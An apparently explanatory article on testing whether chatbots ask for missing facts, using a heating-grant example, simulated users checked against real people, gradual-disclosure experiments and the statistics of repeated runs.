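| Specific, about two facts | "Is anyone in the flat over 75, and what is your household income?" | "No, it's just me and I'm 58. I get £17,400 a year." | Age and income |
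| Broad | "Can you tell me more about your situation?" | "It's a two-bedroom flat and the heating has been off for four days." | None |
| Irrelevant, on the list | "How many bedrooms does the flat have?" | "Two." | None |
| Irrelevant, not on the list | "Which company supplies your gas?" | "I'd have to check." | None |

The user's reply to the broad question is based on the assumption that someone who doesn't know the rules will talk about whatever is on their mind. Some real tenants would mention the landlord, so a tester could reasonably have the user release one decisive fact instead, as long as every tested model gets the same treatment. The user is also designed to answer the question about bedrooms honestly, without saying that it was pointless. The model uses up a question and has to work out from the rule that the answer doesn't matter.

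### How simulated users go wrong

A language model doesn't always follow such instructions. Pranav M R and colleagues told their simulator, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, to answer only what the assistant asked, give one detail at a time and deflect open-ended questions. In October 2026, they reported an audit of its answers to two versions of Qwen3-8B, one trained with a patient simulated user and the other with an impatient one. The simulator gave two or more hidden details in 31% of the 667 audited answers to the first assistant and 20% of the 667 to the second.

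The simulator rarely volunteered anything, since only 1% and 3% of the details it gave were unrelated to the question. But for 81% and 83% of the details, the assistant had named only the topic. In one picture, for example, the hidden details included that a road sign was weathered, had a black outline and showed a horse and buggy. "What does the sign look like?" could bring out all three. Pranav M R and colleagues conclude that the assistants recovered details largely through their own questions. That is fair for pictures, where a user may be happy to describe a whole object. It is less convincing for a test of whether a model can identify which facts matter, because a model could get every fact about the tenant by asking about "your circumstances".

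Such a simulator may also teach models to ask broad questions. When people used the assistant trained with the patient user, it asked more questions like "What should be included in the background?" and fewer yes-or-no questions than the untrained model did. This is consistent with the simulator having rewarded breadth, but the assistant may also have asked broad questions because they suit the task. The audit is also weakened by using the same model as judge and simulator, since the judge may have applied the simulator's standard for what counts as an answer to the question.

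The grant instruction also needs a line for questions that name a topic but no particular fact. If the model asks "Who lives with you?", the simulated user should say "Just me" and leave out their age, so that the model has to ask for it. The log should also record whether the model asked for each fact specifically, asked only about the topic, or received it without asking.

Invented facts are harder to notice because they can sound natural. *CounselTraj* (2026) tells its simulated counselling client to "add small plausible details when they help the conversation". That may make a counselling session livelier, but in a grant case an invented remark about a pension would hint at the tenant's age, as a careless opening message can. *LegalWorld* forbids its clients to invent key facts, and a grant test should rule out invented minor details too.

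One remedy is to check each message before the tested model sees it. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026), a test of models that use outside tools, used a language model to look for eleven kinds of fault in the simulated user's messages and rewrite the faulty ones. It rewrote 536 of 1,272 messages, and the number of defects in those 536 fell by 41.2%. People preferred the new version in 63.3% of 120 pairs. But the defects were counted with fixed rules that look for repetition and empty messages, so the count doesn't show whether the rewriting removed invented or leaked facts. The same model also wrote the messages it checked and corrected.

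The most damaging error a simulated user can make in this kind of test is refusing to answer a good question, because that penalises the behaviour the test is meant to detect. Two annotators working together inspected 220 turns from ABISS, and Sullutrone and colleagues weighted the results to represent 31,891 turns with nine open models. The simulator had labelled 94.6% of the clarifying questions correctly. Its "relevant" labels were right 99.0% of the time, but its "irrelevant" labels were right only 62.9% of the time, so more than a third of the questions it refused deserved an answer.

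When the simulator labelled a model's first question irrelevant, the model later got a relevant reply in only 17% of cases. Some of these first questions were poor, but others were reasonable and the simulator still refused to answer them.

About three quarters of the errors occurred in the 13.6% of turns where the three models disagreed on a label. Labels were correct 70.2% of the time in those turns, compared with 98.4% when all three models agreed. A tester could have a person review the split votes rather than treat ties as irrelevant.

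The annotators found no leaked database code in the 112 replies that gave information. If those replies had been a simple random sample, a true leak rate of up to about 2.7% would still have been consistent with finding none. A small audit can therefore show that leaks are uncommon, but it can't rule them out.

How much an error matters also depends on the disclosure rule. Laban and Hayashi inspected 200 of their simulated conversations (a table caption gives the number as 100). They report that the simulated user, or the programs that process the tested model's answers, made errors in under 5% of conversations, and that errors put the tested model at a disadvantage in under 2%. But only 96% of the user's turns revealed exactly one piece, and the rest revealed more than one or only part of one. If such errors were independent, they would affect 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%, of five-turn conversations.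 So either the errors were concentrated in a few conversations or the 5% figure describes individual turns.

The researchers judged 97.8% of conversations valid overall, partly because the simulator sometimes corrected an early mistake later. That standard is reasonable for their purpose, since a simulator that reveals a piece one turn early would probably have revealed it anyway. In a test of whether the model asks for facts, the same mistake gives the model a fact it might never have requested.

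Zhang and colleagues audited a different step, in which a program reads the simulated user's reply and records which facts it contains. On 50 turns, the program's agreement with two human readers was 0.80 and 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The two readers agreed with each other at 0.84, so the program is almost as reliable as a person at this task. But because the readers judged only what each reply disclosed, the audit would not reveal whether the simulator had wrongly deflected a good question.

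Before testing any model, a tester can check the simulated user for wrongful refusals. *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025), another test built on database queries, includes questions for this kind of check. Some concern ambiguities that annotators had listed. Others are reasonable questions that nobody had listed but that the reference solution can answer. The rest ask for the solution outright, and the simulated user should refuse them.

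For the heating grant, the first group would include many ways of asking about each decisive fact, such as "Is your landlord on board?" and "Did the owner say yes?" The second might include "Do you share the flat with anyone?", and the third "Just tell me whether you qualify." The tester knows the correct reply to every question, so a few dozen questions are enough to find the most common leaks, inventions and wrongful refusals while the instruction is still easy to change.

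## Checking simulated users against real people

A simulated user can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike anyone who would use the chatbot. The tester made the simulated tenant keep its answers short and never mention its landlord unprompted, assuming that real tenants behave this way. Only conversations with real people can show whether that assumption is right.

### The Oxford trial

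The largest medical comparison is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Oxford. Between August and October 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website.

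Each person worked through up to two of ten written scenarios, such as one about a student whose severe headache began suddenly at the cinema. They chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

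Given the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group.

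In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, roughly 26 percentage points less often than when they had the full scenario. People then named a relevant condition at least 34 points less often than the models had mentioned one, because they didn't pick out the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and only about a third were relevant. In a test where the model makes the decision itself, only the first drop matters.

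To find out why it happened, the researchers closely read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message held only part of the information needed, though with so few transcripts the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70%. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. That count combines symptoms the model asked about with ones the user volunteered, so it doesn't show how often the models got users to mention more symptoms by asking.

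One person given the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came. Two others described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency in the model, but if the missing detail made the difference, asking how the headache began would have prevented the bad advice.

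### Three hundred simulated patients

The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. They prompted it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use everyday words, keep messages reasonably short and invent no symptoms, but gave it no rule about disclosing information. Ten simulated patients worked through each scenario with each model, for a total of 300 conversations.

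The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. Their accuracy on the level of care was almost the same as that of the models working alone, but they were less accurate on the conditions. The level-of-care result suggests that they passed on most of the information that mattered for that decision and accepted the advice.

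The simulated patients also varied far less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Rerunning the same prompt therefore added little information, and the 300 conversations were equivalent to closer to 30 independent observations.

The simulation also did not identify which scenarios people would find hard. The researchers fitted a line predicting people's accuracy in each scenario from the simulated patients' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that people scored 10 points higher, on average, in scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher. For the level of care, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. For the conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, respectively. These estimates are rough because each rests on ten scenarios. For example,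 the Command R+ result for conditions is compatible with any slope from about −0.5 to 0.5.

The trial shows that a plausible simulation can greatly overstate how well chatbots perform, but it doesn't show that every simulated user will do so. The simulated patients were given a simple prompt and would have withheld more under a strict disclosure rule. They also had to judge the advice and give the final answer, so their scores depend on more than how they disclosed facts. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask more questions.

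The human participants may not have behaved like real patients either. They were paid £2.25 to act out a scenario, with the symptoms written in front of them and no pain or fear. Real patients might mention more because they are worried, or less because nobody has written down their symptoms.

### How simulated users differ from people

Simulated users are also too helpful in customer-service tests with newer models. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline or shop customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. They then ran 31 simulated users on the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

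People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o when it simulated the user. When asked for a name and postcode, one person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, given the same task, answered in full sentences and added that it couldn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users.

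Simulated users differ from real ones in similar ways in ordinary chatbot conversations. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, May 2026) took 1,000 real conversations from two public collections, summarised what each user was trying to do, and had seven simulated users attempt the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six simulated users built by prompting general models averaged between 309 and 2,102. These six also praised the chatbot more and revealed more about themselves than real users did.

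Three of the simulators in the comparison came in two versions, one playing "a human user" and one with a persona written for the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes. For all three, the persona made the pattern of personal disclosures less like that of real users. This matters to anyone writing hidden facts, because a simulated user given a detailed background tends to talk about it.

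UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, came closest to people on most measures. This is partly because the researchers discarded any UserLM message shorter than 3 words or longer than 25, and because its training data overlapped with the real conversations. It did much worse in the customer-service study, where it used nearly twice as many names, numbers and other identifiers per message as people did, so a simulator that resembles people in one setting needs to be checked again in each new one.

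An average can hide these errors. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people from four countries tried 18 τ-bench shopping tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from those where the agent always failed with a simulated user to those where it always succeeded. This fixed the average simulated success rate at 50%, close to the 45.2% with US participants. But with those participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Some of the first gap may be chance, since an agent that fails a task five times in a row will sometimes succeed on the sixth try.

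The researchers summarise such gaps with a calibration error,

E = Σ (n_b / N) × |s_b − h_b|,

where s_b and h_b are the success rates with simulated users and people in difficulty group b, and n_b / N is that group's share of the human conversations. For US participants, E was 15.1 percentage points, three times the difference between the averages.

### Why a convincing simulator can mislead

In a common check, people try to tell real conversations from simulated ones. For *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot and built a simulator that sets clinical content, emotional state, conversational strategy and communication style separately. Fifteen people judged whether conversations were real and were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Using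 five patient personas and 1,164 cases, the researchers also found that communication style could significantly change the urgency that four language models assigned to a case.

That second finding is a good reason to vary the simulated user's style. The 55% figure is weaker evidence because it shows only that the conversations read naturally, and a chatbot could still make different decisions with real patients.

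Counting features of the text can reveal differences between simulated and real users that readers miss. *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, 2026) found that people identified GPT-4o's simulated patients less often than chance would predict. But across more than 2,000 turns, the simulated patients were more formal than real people and varied less in emotion.

Other differences appear only across a group. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared answers to symptom questionnaires from 17 models playing psychiatric patients with answers from real people. At the same total score, the simulated patients spread their symptoms more widely than people did, and they varied less from one another. Larger models and different prompts didn't remove the pattern. Although any one of these patients might look believable, a chatbot that asked them about symptoms at random would find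 one more often than it would with real people.

The effect on a test of asking is easy to calculate. Let v be the chance that a user volunteers a decisive fact, a the chance that the model asks for it if the user hasn't, and r the chance that the user then answers. The model learns the fact with probability

v + (1 − v) × a × r.

Suppose one chatbot asks about the landlord's consent in 90% of the conversations where the tenant hasn't mentioned it, another asks in 30%, and tenants always answer. If 10% of real tenants mention consent without being asked, the chatbots learn about it in 91% and 37% of all conversations. If 60% of simulated tenants do, those figures rise to 96% and 72%. The gap between the chatbots shrinks from 54 percentage points to 24, yet no single conversation looks strange, because some real tenants also mention consent without being asked.

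Making a simulator sound more human can make its predictions worse. Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, which was closer to the 11% for people. The share of words in the first two messages also moved closer to the human figure. But the simulator expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

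Conversely, GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for similarity to people's communication style, compared with 87.4 between separate groups of people, but its calibration error was 9.6 points, not far from the 8.1 between groups of people. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains simulated users, found that even two measures of realism can rank simulators differently. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 received the highest marks for imitating people's style, but a judge found the trained simulator's conversations harder to distinguish from human ones than theirs.

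### A simulation that predicted human results

Simulated users have predicted some human results well. In October 2026, *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI interviewers, all running on GPT-5.4 mini, on three topics: weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and the use of AI at work. Each interviewer spoke to 30 people per topic, for a total of 450 across all five, and to 30 simulated participants played by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

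Each simulated participant had a short persona, 200 memories and a low, medium or high setting for each of six traits, including how much they talked and how willing they were to disclose sensitive things. Only six of the memories concerned the research topic. For each question, a program retrieved the five memories closest to it in meaning, with some random error to imitate forgetting, and a language model used them to write the reply. This limits how much a participant can reveal in one reply.

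Three experts in qualitative research rated 100 excerpts for realism on a four-point scale. Simulated participants averaged 3.51 and people 3.34, a difference that could be due to chance. The more important check compared interviewers' scores with simulated participants to their scores with people. Across the 15 combinations of interviewer and topic, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.86 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship) over 12 measures, including how much relevant information the interviewer drew out and how many of the planned topics it covered.

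The simulation succeeded at a narrower task than predicting whether a chatbot will reach the right decision. The scores are averages over 30 participants, and a high correlation is possible even if simulated scores are consistently too high or too low. The researchers also set the mix of traits using reports from the same people whose interviews they were predicting, which may have improved the predictions. The correlation was weakest for comfort, at 0.60. Real people who disliked a question tended not to say so until the survey afterwards, whereas simulated participants said things like "I don't really want to get into it", which prompted the interviewer to move on.

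*MirrorBench* (2026) cites another positive case, SimulatorArena, where simulated users with detailed profiles ranked AI assistants much as people did in maths tutoring and document writing. The Oxford simulation's task was harder because it involved predicting which scenarios people would get wrong. A simulator may be accurate enough to compare chatbots but not to estimate how often one will fail.

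### Validating a simulator with a small human sample

For the heating grant, a tester could recruit 200 tenants and randomly assign 40 to each of five models. The tenants can ask about their own households, so they don't have to play a role as participants in the Oxford trial did. Afterwards, each tenant fills in a form giving their age, income, landlord's position and the other facts on the simulator's list, and a program works out the correct decision. The tester then gives each tenant's facts to the simulated user and reruns the conversation with the same model, starting from the tenant's opening message.

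| What to compare | How to measure it | What to adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Message length | Words per message, and the share of messages with three words or fewer | The length limit and the sample replies in the prompt |
| Facts volunteered | Share of decisive facts the user gives before the model asks | The chance that the user mentions each fact unasked |
| Answers refused | Share of relevant questions that get a refusal, "I don't know" or no answer | The chance of each response, set separately for each fact |
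| Results by type of household | Gaps in final sufficiency and final accuracy, combined into a calibration error | The rule for whichever fact causes the largest gap |
| Ranking of models | Order of the five models with people and with simulated users | Nothing directly, because this checks whether the other changes worked |

With 200 conversations, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points, which is small enough to detect a difference such as simulated tenants volunteering a fact in 60% of conversations and real tenants in 10%. For a single model with 40 conversations, the margin is about 15 points, so the ranking of models with similar scores is unreliable. Five models are better than three for this check because two random rankings match one time in 120 with five models, compared with one time in six with three.

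The disclosure rule should be the first thing to adjust, since it affects the results more directly than tone does. Before each conversation, the program can randomly draw which facts this tenant will volunteer and which questions they won't answer, instead of telling the language model to "reveal information gradually". The probabilities come from the human sample. If people who mention their income also tend to mention their age, the program should draw those two facts jointly.

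The tester should make these adjustments using half of the human conversations and check the result on the other half. Zhou and colleagues recommend this separation because a simulator tuned to one set of people will match them better than it matches anyone else. The tester should also keep awkward conversations, since strict screening can remove the terse, confused users whom simulators already fail to imitate. In Zhou and colleagues' study, a GPT-5 judge screened out participants who made too little effort or strayed from their role. When a researcher checked 51 conversations by hand, the judge had rejected 6 of the 40 that the researcher accepted.

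The sample should include the kinds of people who will use the chatbot. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Checking the simulator only against the first group would have understated its error.

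A simulated user doesn't need to match real people in every test. One that never volunteers anything is less realistic, but it shows most clearly whether a model can ask for the facts it needs. A tester can keep this strict version to measure that ability and use the version adjusted to match people to estimate how the model would do with the public. If the models rank differently under the two versions, the human conversations can help show whether volunteered facts are the reason.

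The check needs to be repeated whenever the simulator model changes. When Seshadri and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated user, the same GPT-4o agent's measured success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9%.

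## Running the conversations and the comparisons they need

Suppose a model tells a tenant that the heating grant is due, although the landlord has refused consent. The model may never have asked about consent, may have asked and then lost track of the answer, or may have misread the rule and would have been wrong even if given every fact. All three failures get the same score, so to tell them apart, the tester runs the same case several times and changes only how the model receives the facts.

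### Six runs of the same cases

The table gives invented scores for one model. The cases combine households 3, 5, 6 and 7 with many different opening messages, so a model that guesses gets half of them right.

| Run | How the facts reach the model | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Opening message only | The model must decide at once, without asking anything | 50% |
| Full information | One message in ordinary prose contains every fact | 96% |
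| Joined pieces | One message lists the pieces that the user would otherwise reveal separately | 94% |
| Gradual disclosure | The user reveals one piece per message, whether or not the model asks | 82% |
| Gradual disclosure with recap | The same, and a last message repeats every piece | 90% |
| Facts on request | The user reveals a fact only when the model asks for it | 65% |

The full-information condition tests whether the model can apply the rule when it has all the facts. The model still fails in 4% of cases, which better questions would not fix. Giving it the hidden facts along with the opening message raises its accuracy by 46 points over the opening message alone.

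Splitting a request into pieces means rewording it, which can lose details. The 2-point drop from full information to joined pieces measures the effect of that loss. The further 12-point drop, from 94% to 82%, comes from spreading the same pieces over several messages.

The recap recovers 8 of those 12 points, presumably in cases where the model had overlooked an early fact and only needed a reminder. The other 4 points are harder to explain, because the last message contained everything that the joined message did. Something earlier in the conversation must have lowered the score, most likely the model's own answers.

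Only the run in which the user gives facts on request tests whether the model asks for them. The model scored 17 points lower in that run than with gradual disclosure because it didn't ask all the questions it needed to.

All six runs need the same scoring, and for the grant only the last decision should count. Laban and Hayashi scored each gradual conversation by its best answer, so a model had up to one try per piece of information, but only one when it received everything at once. The extra tries do little harm when the answer is a computer program, which is hard to get right by luck. With a yes-or-no decision they would ruin the test, because a model that said "yes" and later "no" would always have been right at some point.

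### Instructions, reply formats and limits

Whether the system prompt for the grant test should mention questions as well as the rule depends on what the tester wants to learn. There are three main options:

- **No hint:** "Help residents with questions about the heating grant."
- **Permission:** the same, plus "You may ask the resident questions before you decide."
- **Warning:** the same, plus "The resident's first message leaves out facts that you need."

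The version without a hint is closest to what the public uses. If the model asks much more often once the prompt permits questions, it was able to ask but didn't do so by default. If it asks much more often only when the prompt warns that information is missing, it probably failed to detect the gap. Complete requests can't include this warning, because it would be false and would lead the model to ask needless questions.

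Published tests differ widely in how clearly they signal to models that facts may be missing. Laban and Hayashi never told models that a request was incomplete or that more messages would follow. In MT-InfoSeek, Huang and colleagues had models choose at every turn between asking for one fact and giving an answer. Offering that choice is itself a hint, so a good score shows that a model can ask well, but not that it will in ordinary use.

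A forced choice is easy to score, but it leaves out much of what chatbots do, such as answering "Yes, if your landlord agrees" or giving a provisional answer followed by a question. Free text allows both, but then someone has to classify the replies. Laban and Hayashi had GPT-4o-mini sort them into seven types: a complete answer, a single question, several questions, general discussion, a set of conditional answers, a refusal, and an empty reply. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 95% of the labels were right.

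Limits on the length of a conversation can also distort the results. Huang and colleagues stopped most conversations after 10 turns without announcing a limit, and found that this made no significant difference to final sufficiency. A limit on tool calls had a large effect in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), which had models repair software while a simulated user added and changed requirements. GPT 5.1 succeeded in 72% of tasks when it got the whole request at once but in none when the requirements changed, because it kept using up its allowance of 100 tool calls per turn. DeepSeek V3.2, which had twice the allowance, scored 76% both ways. A zero like GPT 5.1's may reflect the allowance more than the model's ability, so the log should record every conversation that ends at a limit.

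The tester must also decide how many questions the model may ask per message. Huang and colleagues found that on logic puzzles and gene-regulation problems, models often gathered more of the necessary facts when they spread a fixed number of questions over more turns. This makes sense because each answer can guide the next question. But on arithmetic problems, a limit of one question per turn often led models to stop early and guess.

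For the grant, asking one question at a time, starting with age, takes fewer questions on average than asking all three at once, but the user has to reply more often. Neither is clearly better for the user, so the simplest policy is to let the chatbot choose how many questions to ask at once.

### The founding experiment

Most later work on gradual disclosure builds on Laban and Hayashi's experiment, released in May 2025. They tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on about 600 requests. The six tasks were writing programs, database queries and commands for other software, solving school maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising sets of about 20 documents. Each model handled each request ten times under each of three conditions: full information, joined pieces and gradual disclosure. The experiment produced over 200,000 conversations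 and cost about $5,000.

Scores were lower with gradual disclosure than with full information in 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task that have results. The exception was Command A on captions, which gained 0.2 points. When the pieces were joined, models kept 95.1% of their full-information score on average, so rewording explains little of the fall.

The paper gives two figures for the drop in scores that seem not to match. Its introduction says scores fell from 90 to 65, which is 25 points or 28%, while its abstract reports an average drop of 39%. The researchers calculated the 39% by dividing each model's score when information was revealed gradually by its score with full information, task by task. These ratios average 61%, which is a drop of 39%.

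The mismatch comes from the starting scores. Captions and summaries are scored on stricter scales, on which even the best model got only 55 and 31 out of 100 with full information. Averaged over all six tasks, the published scores fall from 65.7 to 39.3. This 26-point drop is close to the 25 points in the introduction, but it is 40% of a lower starting score. The introduction's figures of 90 and 65 are closer to strong models' scores on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, where GPT-4.1 averaged 94 with full information and 63 with gradual disclosure.

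The researchers split 31 requests into anything from two to eight pieces, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did worse even with only two. Translation was an exception. When the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, neither model's score fell much, because later sentences rarely change how to translate earlier ones. When a user wants advice, though, a single late fact can overturn the whole decision.

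### Aptitude and unreliability

Because each model tried each request ten times, Laban and Hayashi could also ask how much its results varied. Let S₁ to S_N be a model's scores, from 0 to 100, in N runs of one request. They define

average performance P = (S₁ + … + S_N) / N,

aptitude A = the 90th percentile of the scores,

unreliability U = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile.

Aptitude is roughly how well the model performs on its good runs, and unreliability is the difference in performance between its good and bad runs. Both are then averaged over requests.

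Suppose a model decides ten grant cases ten times each and is right in 60 of the 100 runs. If it is always right on six cases and always wrong on four, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it is right in six or seven of the ten runs on nine cases and never right on the tenth, its aptitude and unreliability are both 90. The paper also gives a mixed example, in which three cases are always right, five are right in six of ten runs, and two are always wrong. It reports an unreliability of 60 for this example, but the formula gives 50.

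When models received the information gradually instead of all at once, their aptitude fell by 16% on average and their unreliability rose by 112%. A model's good and bad runs of the same request differed by about 50 points. The researchers conclude that models can mostly still do the tasks, but much less consistently.

The choice of measures exaggerates this contrast. When every score is either 0 or 100, a case the model gets right in two to eight runs out of ten has an aptitude and an unreliability of 100 each. A fall from ten successes to three therefore counts entirely as lost reliability. For yes-or-no decisions, it is clearer to report how many cases the model got right in every run, in some runs and in none.

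Making the model's output less random didn't solve the problem. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o's unreliability was still about 30 with gradual disclosure, compared with 2.8 with full information. Even at that setting, a model's output can vary slightly, and a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

### Why scores fall

Repeating the facts at the end recovers part of the score lost to gradual disclosure. On the four right-or-wrong tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when the pieces were joined, 59.1 when they were disclosed gradually and 76.6 when a final recap was added. GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4, 50.4 and 66.5. The recap also gave each model one more attempt, which could have raised its best score even without the reminder.

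A recap is hard to use in practice, because nobody knows which message will be the last. Laban and Hayashi therefore also tried repeating all the earlier pieces in every message. This helped less than the recap, raising GPT-4o to 65.3 and GPT-4o-mini to 61.8.

One of the four causes they propose is that models answer too soon, which fits the much lower scores in conversations where the first attempt came early. Another is that models build on their own wrong attempts instead of starting afresh. Even the correct programs were 27% longer after gradual disclosure than with full information. A third is that models neglect the middle of a conversation. In summaries written after eight batches of documents, 20% of citations were to the last batch but only 8% each to the second and third.

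The last proposed cause is wordiness. On five of the six tasks, a model's runs with the shortest replies scored 10% to 50% higher than its runs with the longest replies to the same request. Long replies may introduce assumptions that the model later treats as the user's. But a model may also write more after it has made errors, so the length could be an effect of those errors. The scores of the two models that reason at length before replying, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell about as much as the other models' scores when requests were revealed gradually.

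Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, directly tested how a model's own replies affect its final answer. They took finished conversations, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the final answer again. Scores rose by 2.7 points on average. The average gap between full information and gradual disclosure was 18.6 points across their five models, so replacing the earlier replies closed only about a seventh of it.

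The average change is small because large gains and losses offset each other. Scores rose by 22.3 points on commands for other software but fell by 13.3 on programs, where the earlier replies presumably contained useful work. On the right-or-wrong tasks, 303 of the 595 conversations that had failed now succeeded, while 195 of the 1,329 that had succeeded now failed. Some of these reversals are due to chance, since a model may give a different answer each time. Still, the result is a reason not to simply delete a chatbot's earlier replies.

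### Has the effect shrunk?

Laban's team repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026), the average drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programs.

In their September 2026 study, Jinnan Li and colleagues compared old and new models more fairly by running them under the same conditions. GPT-4o lost 19.3 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7. Luna's loss is nearly a third smaller than GPT-4o's but still far from zero.

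*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 24 September 2026) reused 414 of Laban and Hayashi's requests. Across eight models, average accuracy fell from 91.7% with full information to 55.4% with gradual disclosure. The table compares two of these models with older ones from the same companies. Each cell gives the full-information score, then the gradual-disclosure score.

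| Task | GPT-4.1 (2025 study) | GPT-5.6 Luna (2026 study) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025 study) | Claude Sonnet 5 (2026 study) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 97 → 73 | 96 → 93 | 78 → 66 | 97 → 88 |
| Database queries | 93 → 46 | 94 → 43 | 94 → 35 | 94 → 42 |
| Software commands | 95 → 63 | 87 → 41 | 95 → 33 | 95 → 51 |
| School maths | 92 → 71 | 95 → 77 | 85 → 70 | 95 → 65 |
| Average | 94 → 63 | 93 → 64 | 88 → 51 | 95 → 62 |

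The newer models lose far less on programs, at least in the OpenAI pair, but they show no such clear progress on the other tasks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the newer models because Chen and colleagues scored only the final response, while the 2025 study credited the best one.

On the database task, five of the eight models, from several developers, got 45 or 46 of the 107 queries right with gradual disclosure. Such close agreement between unlike models suggests that something in the test limited them all, such as details lost in the rewording. A run with joined pieces would help settle this, but the study doesn't include one.

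Chen and colleagues also tested users who do more than reveal facts. Accuracy fell by a further 4.4 points when the user asked two extra questions about a detail already given, though the questions changed nothing. When the user suggested a change and then withdrew it, accuracy was 8.1 points lower than with plain gradual disclosure. A tenant who says "My mum might move in. Actually, no, she won't" could therefore make the case harder without changing the right decision. Tack and colleagues also had simulated users revise details and switch tasks. In July 2026, they reported that GPT 5.5's score on school maths fell from 99.0% to 80.5% after six such developments.

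The drop is smaller when models answer factual questions using documents. For *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) ran 1.5 million conversations in September 2026 with ten models, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.6 Luna. Before each reply, a search program looked up passages related to what the user had said. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the program searched with all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest. Unreliability rose by 47%.

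These smaller drops don't show that the effect is fading, since the questions called for short answers and half-right answers earned partial credit. The cause of the drops depended on the search method. Some methods lost much of their accuracy when the question was split into pieces, even with all the pieces in one message, because the new wording made the search return the wrong passages. With others, the search found the right passages but the model failed to combine them. For some search methods, repeating the earlier pieces nearly eliminated the drop, which it had not done for GPT-4o without documents.

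The effect has shrunk modestly on average, most clearly in programming. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. In all of them the user volunteers the facts, so they can't show whether newer models have become better at asking.

### Repeated runs and uncertainty

One run per case is enough to estimate a model's average score, but it can't show which decisions would change on a second run. Repeating every case can show this, but ten runs of the same household are not ten independent pieces of evidence, because a model that misreads the rule for that household will probably misread it every time.

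Let m be the number of cases and n the number of runs of each. Let B be the variance between cases in the model's chance of success, and W the average variance between runs of the same case. The variance of the model's average score is then

B/m + W/(mn).

Extra runs shrink only the second term. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time over 100 cases with ten runs each, and B and W are both 0.12. The margin of error is about 7 percentage points. A tester who treated the 1,000 conversations as independent would report 3 points, and might announce a difference between two models that is due only to chance. Spreading the 1,000 conversations over 500 cases, with two runs each, would reduce the true margin to about 4 points. Writing more cases is therefore usually better than adding runs, with only a subset of cases repeated many times to see how much the decisions vary.

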